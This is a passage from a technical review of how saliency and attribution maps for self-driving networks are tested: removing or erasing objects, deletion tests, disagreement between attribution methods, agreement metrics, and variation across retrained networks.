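Human judgement might be an easier source of ground truth, since people can often tell which road users a driver needs to watch. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected such judgements in *Causal Agents* for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of recorded traffic scenes. Five people watched each scene and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that could influence the self-driving car. An agent counted as causal if at least one person marked it, and 24% of the causal agents were marked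 by only one person. Even under this generous rule, an average of only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal.

The researchers then deleted agents from the input of several forecasting networks, which predict the self-driving car's own trajectory from a map and a list of tracked agents. They measured the error of the best of six predicted trajectories before and after the deletion. Averaged over the networks, the size of the change per scene was:

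| Agents removed | Average change in error (metres) |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 |

Removing causal agents had nearly three times the effect of removing the same number of other agents, so the networks depended more on the agents that people marked as causal. But removing all the agents that people considered irrelevant still changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the network.

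A simple average would have hidden this. For MultiPath++, one of the networks, the mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the predictions got better in many scenes and worse in others. The error changed by an average of 0.141 metres in either direction. Even this figure can miss an effect, since a prediction can move from one side of the recorded path to the other and have the same error as before. A test of a saliency map should therefore compare the new prediction with the old one, not with the recorded path.

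Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the sensitivity. One is that the networks may have been using parked cars to infer where the road was, because some of their predictions did not follow the road layout once the non-causal agents were removed. A faithful map would highlight those parked cars, but anyone grading it against the human labels would mark it wrong.

Another explanation is that scenes with very few agents were rare in training, so the networks responded badly to them. Networks trained with some stationary agents randomly missing were less sensitive, and in one comparison the change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. This fits both explanations, because such training makes empty scenes more familiar and makes the network less likely to rely on parked cars. Deleting one agent at a time keeps the scene closer to the training data than deleting nearly all of them.

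Removing agents one at a time can miss real causes. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the car's path. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the way, so a tester would conclude that both are irrelevant. The relevance scores for PlanT 2.0 have this weakness, and so does Kim and Canny's filter, which may have deleted some real causes from its maps. Removing objects in pairs catches such cases, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs. A tester can save time by pairing only objects of the same kind in the same part of the road.

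### Erasing objects from camera images

To move or remove an object in a camera network's input, the tester has to edit pixels, and the edit itself can affect the output. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied networks that generate a written reason for each manoeuvre before planning it. They erased the object named in the reason and ran the network again. The networks use images from several cameras at several moments, so they had to erase each object from every frame in which it was visible. For one network, erasing 157 objects required 1,332 masks.

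Before choosing an editing tool, the researchers had five people rate the results of three candidates from one to five. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. Its lead over the next-best tool was largest for removing the traces an object leaves outside its own outline, such as shadows, reflections and glare (4.67 against 3.44). They also discarded scenes in which such traces remained. In one, the editing tool had erased a vehicle but left the red glow of its tail lights on the road. A network that brakes for the glow would still brake, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the vehicle had no influence.

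High ratings from people don't guarantee that the network will process an edited frame like an ordinary one. A useful control is to edit a patch of empty road of the same size at a similar distance. If erasing a van changes the steering by 1.5° and editing the empty patch changes it by 0.4°, then about 1.1° is a better estimate of the van's effect, assuming the effects of the van and the editing add.

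This control would have helped in *What Do They See?*, which erased objects from street scenes one at a time. On average, the object with the largest effect in a scene covered 38,706 pixels, and the object with the second-largest effect covered 13,932. Large objects are often close to the car and so more likely to matter, but erasing them also replaces more of the image. Size doesn't explain all of the effect, though. Removing a red traffic light moved the planned trajectory by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, and red and green lights should be about the same size. The researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

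The planner in that study, Alpamayo 1, samples its trajectories at random, and the object rankings varied between runs. Over three random seeds, only 5.7% of all objects kept exactly the same rank, and 39.7% of the top three stayed in the top three. In a scene with 15 objects, random ranking would keep about 4% of the top three in place across all runs, so the larger effects were partly repeatable. The paper concludes from the unstable ranks that the model rarely relies on a single object. Sampling noise seems at least as likely an explanation, because objects with almost no effect can easily swap ranks. The instability also limits how well any saliency map can agree with this ground truth. The tester should average over more runs, or compare only objects whose effects are clearly larger than the noise.

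Manalu and colleagues also blanked the camera images to get a reference scale for each network. If blanking them moves a trajectory by 4 metres and erasing a pedestrian moves it by 0.4 metres, the pedestrian's effect is 10% of the reference. This makes it easier to compare networks that differ in overall sensitivity. The scale is rough because a network's response to black frames may be a poor guide to how it uses ordinary ones.

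### How the replacement changes the result

Many evaluations remove small patches instead of whole objects. A deletion test removes patches from the highest saliency score to the lowest and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans, with four ways of removing a patch. The first two filled it with a black or white value far outside the range of the scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image alone and stopped the transformer from drawing on the patch at all. These are the areas for some of their methods, on 116 test scans:

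| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to the rollout calculation, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random patch removal when the test used black patches but much better than random when it used attention masking, so an engineer who tested only with black patches might have rejected a useful method.

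Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence is thin for the two best methods, whose scores differ by at most 0.010 with overlapping confidence intervals. The comparison with random removal is more convincing, since the best method beat it by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.009 with black patches. The black patches seem to have disrupted the network so badly that it hardly mattered which parts of the scan they covered.

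The network was right on only 57% of the scans, and a driving network may respond differently to each replacement. But the test is easy to repeat on a transformer planner that divides its camera images into patches. Attention masking has limits there too, because masking the patches that contain a van leaves its shadow in neighbouring patches, and the planner may never have been trained on images with missing patches.

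*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the fills that remove information most effectively also make an image unfamiliar to the network soonest. Filling the gaps with an inpainting model didn't solve this problem.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes in a review of deletion tests that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the object's class. For example, a network can still recognize a pedestrian from a grey patch with the same outline. The same review describes ROAR, a test that retrains the network on images with the patches removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. ROAR then measures what the retrained network needs. That network may have learned to use other cues, so an engineer can't use the result as ground truth for what the network already in the car depends on.

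Deletion scores also depend on the network's initial confidence. If a pedestrian detector's confidence starts at 0.9 and falls linearly to zero, the area under the curve is 0.45. If it starts at 0.5, the area is 0.25. The lower area makes the second map look more faithful, although both rank the patches equally well. This matters in comparisons such as daytime against night-time images, because detections at night are often weaker. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections with similar initial confidence.

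### Adding objects

A tester who adds an object doesn't have to guess what was behind it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs ordinary scenes with versions that contain something the car should ignore. In one, a picture of a walking child or a red light appears on an advertisement or bus stop. In another, a crowd stands on the pavement. CARLA's standard scenarios include pedestrians only when they matter to the driving, so a network trained on them may have learned to react to any pedestrian.

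The benchmark tests driving, but its pairs could also test saliency maps. If the network brakes when the printed child appears, the advertisement caused the braking, and a faithful map of the brake output should highlight it, even if that looks odd. The simulator renders both versions, so neither contains editing marks. The tester should compare the two versions at the same moment and from the same position. Once the car brakes in one of them, its view of the road changes, and later frames no longer differ only by the picture.

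## When attribution methods disagree about one network

Removing an object measures its effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every object, so engineers usually look at saliency maps first. Two attribution methods often mark different parts of the same frame. In the traffic-sign study, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM led to opposite conclusions about whether correlated backgrounds drew one network's attribution away from the sign. In PlanT 2.0, attention often selected a vehicle whose removal had no measurable effect. A disagreement can mean that one method is faulty, but correctly calculated methods can also disagree.

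### Four correct answers about one braking decision

Suppose a network's braking output is $f=\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the signal for a lead car and $b$ is the signal for a red light. In one frame, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, so the output is 0.9. The baseline is an empty road, where both signals are zero.

| Method | Lead car | Red light | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast would braking change if this signal changed slightly? |
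| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | 0 | Which signal raises the braking as both grow in proportion from zero? |
| Removing one at a time | 0.1 | 0 | How much less would the car brake without this hazard, if the other stayed? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.4 | How much braking does this hazard add, averaged over both orders of arrival? |

The gradient and integrated gradients assign zero attribution to the red light because the lead-car signal is larger both in this frame and at every point on the line from the baseline. Removing the lead car only reduces braking from 0.9 to 0.8 because the red light remains, and removing the red light changes nothing. Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders. If the lead car is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the light contributes nothing. If the light is added first, it contributes 0.8 and the lead car contributes 0.1. The averages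 are 0.5 for the lead car and 0.4 for the light.

Three of the four answers would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether this network responds to red lights. The gradient and integrated gradients can also change abruptly. If the red-light signal rises to 0.91, braking increases by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes $(0, 1)$ and integrated gradients become $(0, 0.91)$. The Shapley values become $(0.45, 0.46)$.

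The methods disagree because the network takes the maximum of the two signals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all give the exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. If the network added the two signals, all four methods would give $(0.9, 0.8)$.

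*GRANITE* (2026) points out that methods can also disagree about a linear effect, because they fill in missing features differently. Suppose braking equals the lead-car signal, and the network ignores whether the lead car's brake lights are on. The signal averages zero across the dataset but 0.6 when the brake lights are on. In a frame with the lights on and a signal of 0.9, a method that fills in the missing signal independently of the lights gives the lights an attribution of zero. A method that uses the lights to guess the missing signal gives the lights a Shapley value of 0.3 and the signal 0.6. The second calculation describes what the lights reveal about the likely braking, but it is a poor guide to what this network uses.

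Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as solutions to one problem. Each fits a simple linear function $g$ to the network around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ in how they measure mismatch and which changes they use. The plain gradient uses vanishingly small noise, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, uses larger noise. Integrated gradients dims the whole input by a random factor. Kernel SHAP switches parts on and off in many combinations, and occlusion switches off one part at a time.

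The size of the noise alone can change SmoothGrad's attribution. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each signal, the lead-car signal stays larger about 76% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives $(0.76, 0.24)$. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it gives almost exactly $(1, 0)$.

Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of the input must fit badly in another, unless the network is as simple as $g$. In the braking example, the gradient's linear function is $g=a$. It is exact while the lead-car signal is larger, but it predicts no braking for a red light on an otherwise empty road. An explanation can therefore be best only for a specified neighbourhood. The framework doesn't cover guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, so it can't explain their disagreements.

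### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. Nearly all of them (24) said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into scores for the $k$ features with the largest absolute attribution:

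- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top $k$ that both lists contain.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that both lists contain in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

Take two maps of one steering frame, with $k=4$ and positive scores meaning left:

| Position | Map A | Map B |
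|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane line, +6 | Lane line, +5 |
| 2 | Van, −4 | Van, +4 |
| 3 | Kerb, +3 | Shadow, −3 |
| 4 | Billboard, +2 | Kerb, +2 |

Both lists include the lane line, van and kerb, so feature agreement is 0.75. The lane line and van have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because the lane line and kerb have matching signs. Only the lane line matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. For steering, the most serious conflict is the van's opposite signs, which feature agreement does not reflect.

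Two further measures, Spearman rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how two methods rank a set of features chosen by the user. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

All of these scores should be compared with the level expected by chance. If a frame has $n$ objects, the top-$k$ lists from two random rankings have an expected feature agreement of $k/n$. In one of their main comparisons, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. This may partly explain why feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures.

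### What the 2022 study found

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. One was LIME, which switches parts of the input on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

For an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. The researchers suggest that the size of the parts being scored may affect agreement. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods. Adding up the pixel scores inside each region before comparing the gradient maps would separate the effect of size from the effect of method.

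On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. This pattern fits the work of Han and colleagues, in which the first pair adds noise to the input and the second scales it. Methods that perturb the input in similar ways give similar results, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

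Of the 25 people interviewed, 21 said they had often encountered disagreements in their work. In a separate online study, participants chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They picked Kernel SHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons for a choice were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with the participant's intuition (32%).

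Fourteen participants had met disagreements between methods in their own work. Half of them used personal rules to resolve these, such as picking a favourite method, 36% had no way to resolve them, and 14% suggested a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents about 12 people. The survey is good evidence that the problem exists, but gives only a rough estimate of how common each response is.

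### Work from 2025 and 2026

A single map may reveal little about a network even if nobody disputes it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that one explanation of one input gives no tangible information about a complex network unless its developer can show that the network is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, in the braking frame above, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ both for $f=\max(a,b)$ and for a network that computes $f=a$, but only the first network brakes at a red light when there is no lead car.

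The conclusion seems too strong for a map that an engineer combines with other tests, but it is right about a map presented alone. According to the paper, such explanations in their current form would probably not be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

*GRANITE* looks for regions of the input space where methods agree. With $f=\max(a,b)$, such a region contains the frames with only one hazard. If $a=0.9$ and $b=0$, integrated gradients, removal and Shapley values all give $(0.9, 0)$. An engineer could therefore start with scenes with one clear reason to brake and treat scenes with several reasons separately.

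Even one method can produce conflicting maps when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) altered patches of radar images and measured the effect on a flood-detection network. They varied the size and shape of the patches and used five kinds of replacement, including the darkest value, a patch from elsewhere and the original pixels in shuffled order. Some combinations produced contradictory maps. Smooth water often looks dark in radar images, so a dark patch could add apparent water instead of removing information.

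### Explaining and predicting risk in three planners

Yang and colleagues compared attribution methods on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three end-to-end driving networks that plan a trajectory from six camera views. They used scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

Their own method divides the images into small regions and looks for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the plan. With $V$ the set of all regions and $P(S)$ the trajectory planned when only $S$ is visible,

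$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert P(S)-P(V)\rVert_2, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert P(V\setminus S)-P(V)\rVert_2$$

Sufficiency is highest when $S$ alone reproduces the original trajectory, and necessity is high when removing $S$ changes the trajectory a lot. The method adds the two scores with chosen weights. To save time, it first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then ranks the regions within each group. A region's attribution is the amount it adds to the combined score when the method reaches it in the ranking.

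In the braking example with equal weights, this search picks the lead car first, with a score of 1.0, and then the red light, with a score of 0.8. Each score is exactly twice the region's Shapley value. This relationship generally doesn't hold with more than two regions, because Shapley values average over every order of the regions and the search follows only one. The method can still credit a second hazard that removing regions one at a time would miss.

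The researchers compared it with RISE and with EAGLE, which runs the greedy search without grouping the regions first. Lower values are better in the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring regions first, and higher values are better in the insertion test, which reveals those regions first.

| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320.0 |
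| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289.4 |
| BridgeAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 267.6 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539.0 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,360.6 |
| UniAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,269.8 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203.4 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658.4 |
| GenAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 173.6 |

EAGLE had the best scores throughout, and the new method took about a fifth to a quarter as long. On UniAD, the new method's insertion score is closer to RISE's than to EAGLE's, although the paper describes the method as far ahead of RISE and close behind EAGLE on every measure.

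These tests also favour the two search methods, which optimized nearly what the tests measured. Insertion measures almost the same thing as sufficiency, and deletion almost the same thing as necessity, and all three methods used the same regions and masking. The results show that the search works, but they aren't independent evidence that its maps describe how the planner handles unmasked images.

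In the second part of the study, the researchers tested whether the maps could predict whether a planned path would hit an obstacle. They based the predictions on three numbers computed from each map: its entropy, the spread of attribution within each camera image, and the inequality between cameras. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without a collision. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

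| Information used | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps from Yang and colleagues' method | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Maps from RISE | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Ten scene measurements, no maps | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |

The average AUROC for predicting collisions from map statistics fell from 0.77 to 0.67 when the researchers replaced their own method with RISE. Their method still averaged 0.77 on new scenes, so the signal seems real. But for two of the three planners, the RISE maps predicted collisions less well than scene measurements such as the car's speed and the number of nearby objects. Adding these measurements to the statistics from the researchers' own maps raised the AUROC to between 0.772 and 0.802.

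### Why risk prediction does not establish faithfulness

The three numbers don't measure which objects a map marks. If every map in the study were flipped from left to right within each camera image, a map that had correctly marked a cyclist on the right would instead mark an empty pavement on the left. The entropy, the spread and the inequality between cameras would not change, so neither would the AUROC.

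A map can also predict risk for reasons that have little to do with the planner. For example, crowded streets may produce both scattered maps and more collisions. Yang and colleagues checked this against object counts and other scene measurements, which makes the explanation less likely, but they didn't calculate the same three numbers from an edge detector. If an edge detector also reached 0.77, the prediction would need no information about the planner.

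A faithful map may also fail to predict risk. If a planner stops for a single pedestrian, its map should concentrate on that pedestrian, but the map might also concentrate there if the planner detects the pedestrian and still plans a path that hits them.

The researchers consider the lower AUROC with RISE consistent with its lower faithfulness scores. Random masks also add noise, which alone could weaken the prediction. EAGLE would better test whether more faithful maps predict collisions better, because it had the best insertion and deletion scores. If they do, its AUROC should be at least 0.77. The researchers computed EAGLE maps for 1,000 samples but report no AUROC for them. They warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate and recommend separate tests in which the planner drives.

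### A procedure for handling a disagreement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that choosing between two explanations usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. That is true of how to divide credit between the lead car and the red light, but an experiment can determine whether the car would still brake without the lead car. Some disagreements also arise because a method is wrong. Zhang and colleagues knew every pixel relevant to their hand-built network, and found that methods disagreed even there.

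1. **State the question before looking at the maps.** "Why did the car brake?" is too vague. "How much less would it brake if the red light were green and everything else stayed the same?" specifies the output, the change and the comparison.
2. **Make the maps comparable.** Use the same output, baseline and image regions wherever the methods allow it, and add up the scores for each object. Repeat any method with a random component to find its noise floor. If the maps now agree, the disagreement came from the settings.
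3. **Drop the methods that fail the randomization tests.** For a question about steering, this rules out VisualBackProp. Methods that pass stay in the comparison.
4. **Intervene where the remaining maps disagree.** Choose the objects with the largest differences, edit them in the input, and compare the change in output with the noise floor. Test likely substitutes together as well as separately.
5. **Repeat this on frames from other clips.** A method that wins on one frame may have done so by chance. Record the cases that remain unresolved.

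For the braking network, the fourth step takes four runs. Braking is 0.9 with both hazards, 0.8 with only the red light, 0.9 with only the lead car and 0 with neither. Either hazard is therefore enough to make the car brake, which the engineer could not tell from any one of the four pairs of scores.

Suppose that in a real frame, integrated gradients attributes 1.6° of the steering to a van and 0.2° to a guardrail, while Kernel SHAP attributes 0.3° to the van and 1.5° to the guardrail. Erasing the van changes the steering by 0.2°, erasing the guardrail changes it by 1.4°, and editing an empty patch changes it by 0.1°. Kernel SHAP therefore better predicts the effect of removing each object in this frame. This result would be much weaker evidence if the engineer had tried several editing tools before choosing the map that matched the intervention.

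An occlusion map will always match a test that removes objects one by one with the same editing tool, because both perform the same calculation. The effects measured in the test already show which objects matter, and the map only displays them. Maps from other methods are more useful for choosing which objects to test when a scene contains too many to remove individually.

The engineer should never choose the map that looks best. In the earlier example of a network that relied on a guardrail, the engineer would pick the map that highlights the lane line, which would hide the fault. Trying more methods makes the problem worse. If each of six methods had an independent 30% chance of highlighting the lane line whatever the network used, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1-0.7^6$, or about 88%.

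### Averaging the maps

Averaging avoids picking a favourite, and it works well against independent random errors, such as those in repeated RISE runs. Different methods often share their errors, though. If $m$ maps have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r]}{m}$$

Averaging five maps that each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of $r=0.8$ reduces the variance by only 16%, to $0.84\sigma^2$. If the methods all favour strong edges, their average will too.

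It is also unclear what the average measures, because it depends on which methods happen to be included. If each pair of scores in the braking example is scaled to sum to one, the four methods average about 0.89 for the lead car and 0.11 for the red light. Leaving out the gradient raises the red light's share to 0.15, although the network hasn't changed.

Averaging maps can also hide disagreement about the direction of an effect. If one method attributes 2° of left steering to a van and another attributes 2° of right steering to it, the average is zero, the same as if both had found no effect. Anyone who averages maps should also show the spread between methods.

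Averaging makes more sense when every map is used to answer a version of the same question. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the Shapley calculation is an average over paths from the baseline to the input, each switching the features on in a different order, as in the braking example. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines, which is reasonable for the same reason, provided the engineer states which baselines were used.

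*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that attribution methods agree more. This could be a real improvement if the network becomes closer to linear, since many methods then agree for good reason. But the training rewards agreement, so agreement afterwards is weak evidence of faithfulness, as the guided attention maps of CIL++ were. The training also changes the network, so the new maps can't explain the decisions of the network already in the car.

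## When retrained networks give different maps

Retraining a network can change its saliency maps even when the architecture, training data and attribution method stay the same. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, which the software generates from a number called the seed. Two networks that differ only in their seeds often match in accuracy but have clearly different maps for the same frame.

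Sometimes the two networks depend on different parts of the scene, so faithful maps should differ. In other cases they depend on the same parts, and the attribution method exaggerates small differences that hardly affect the steering. An engineer who sees only the maps can't tell which has happened.

### Networks that learn different cues

In the earlier guardrail example, a network could work out the right steering angle from either the lane line or the guardrail. Call the two results $a$ and $b$. They are always equal in the training data, so every network of the form

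$$f = wa + (1-w)b$$

fits the data equally well. One seed might lead to $w=0.9$ and another to $w=0.2$. On a bend that calls for 5°, both networks steer 5°. Without the guardrail ($b=0$), the first steers 4.5° and the second only 1°. A faithful map should be brightest on the lane line for the first network and on the guardrail for the second.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, then tested them on ordinary photographs, on heavily altered copies, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

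| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted which networks would do best on the altered copies. These results don't involve saliency maps, so an unstable attribution method can't explain them. The networks had learned different things, although the accuracies don't show which features each one used.

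Ten networks that grade photographs of the retina gave a similar result. They differed only in the random initial weights for fine-tuning, and their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data. A carmaker that fits a new camera could have the same problem.

Comparing networks trained with different seeds won't reveal every bad cue. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong cue and every network tends to have the same defect. If a dashboard light predicts braking better than the road does, all the networks may learn to use it. Their maps could then agree perfectly even though all the cars would fail to brake.

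### Maps that change more than the output

Let $x_i$ be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and let two steering networks differ by a small ripple:

$$f_2(x) = f_1(x) + 0.05\sin(200\,x_i)$$

The two networks' steering never differs by more than 0.05°. The measured effect of removing an object is the difference between two outputs, so it can differ between the networks by at most 0.1°. But their gradients at pixel $i$ differ by $10\cos(200\,x_i)$, which can be as much as 10° per unit of brightness. One network's gradient map could mark this pixel strongly while the other's leaves it dark.

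Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a stronger result for classifiers with two classes. For any such classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except close to the decision boundary. They construct it by adding a constant to $g$ in each decision region, which makes the sign of the score match the first classifier's label without changing the gradient.

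Steering networks have less freedom to differ in their gradients, because two networks that output the same angle for every possible image must have the same gradient. Networks that match only on road scenes can still have different gradients, because most changes to a single pixel produce an image that no camera would record, and training does little to determine the output for such images.

To see how much gradients vary in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, changing only the seed. They compared the gradient maps of many pairs of networks on the same inputs. As a reference, they also compared maps of different inputs within one network. These are five of the seven datasets:

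| Dataset | Similarity score | Same input, different seeds | Different inputs, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | SSIM | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Colon tissue images | SSIM | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| German Credit | Rank correlation | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Epileptic seizures | Rank correlation | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Taiwanese Credit | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.35 |

For Fashion MNIST, two networks' maps of the same item were less alike than one network's maps of two unrelated items, but on the tissue images the maps hardly changed with the seed. An engineer can't assume either result for a driving network. The last column is also only a rough guide, because the reference for Fashion MNIST was 0.78 instead of 0.50 when the researchers repeated the study by removing one training example instead of changing the seed.

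Black and colleagues suggest that the networks reach their predictions for different reasons. They may be right, but they also prove that gradients can differ without any change in the labels, so the maps alone can't show that the reasons differ.

### Signal and noise across 30 networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, compared more attribution methods. For each architecture and dataset, they trained 30 networks with different seeds and computed the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$. If the variation is independent between networks, the ratio also gives the approximate cosine similarity of two networks' maps, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones:

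$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

The table shows the published ratios for ResNet18 classifiers on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with the similarities that follow from them.

| Method | SNR | Approximate similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
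| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |

All 30 networks had a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%, but the noise in their input gradients was about 70% larger than the signal.

The table measures how consistent each method's maps are across retrained networks, not how faithful they are. A method that always showed the same blob in the centre would have an infinite SNR because its maps would never vary. Top-layer Grad-CAM probably scores higher because its coarse grid can't show small differences between networks. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have scored poorly because it responds to the particular features each network uses. Some methods, including LIME, also use random samples, so part of their variation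 may have come from the sampling rather than the retraining.

Using the same initial weights for every network helped only a little. In a separate comparison of ResNet18 networks, it raised the SNR of the gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, cutting the noise variance relative to the signal by about 30%. The remaining noise came from other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. In small networks trained on Fashion MNIST, extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small area) all lowered the SNR, while wider layers raised it.

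Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the SNR by a factor of about $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$. This suited Woerl and colleagues, who wanted to learn about the data rather than about any one network. For a car, averaging the maps makes sense only if the car also averages the outputs of the same networks. The gradient of an average output is the average of the gradients, so the mean gradient map is exactly the gradient map of the combined network. In the guardrail example, averaging the two networks' maps gives the lane line 55% of the credit and the guardrail 45%, which is wrong for each network.

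### Separating the sources of variation

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* examined which random choices in training matter most. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained separate groups of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only dropout in each group, and compared maps from four attribution methods. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between networks' top features the most. On images, the effects of the three differed less. The researchers compared maps only where two networks predicted the same class, but they warn that different maps still don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

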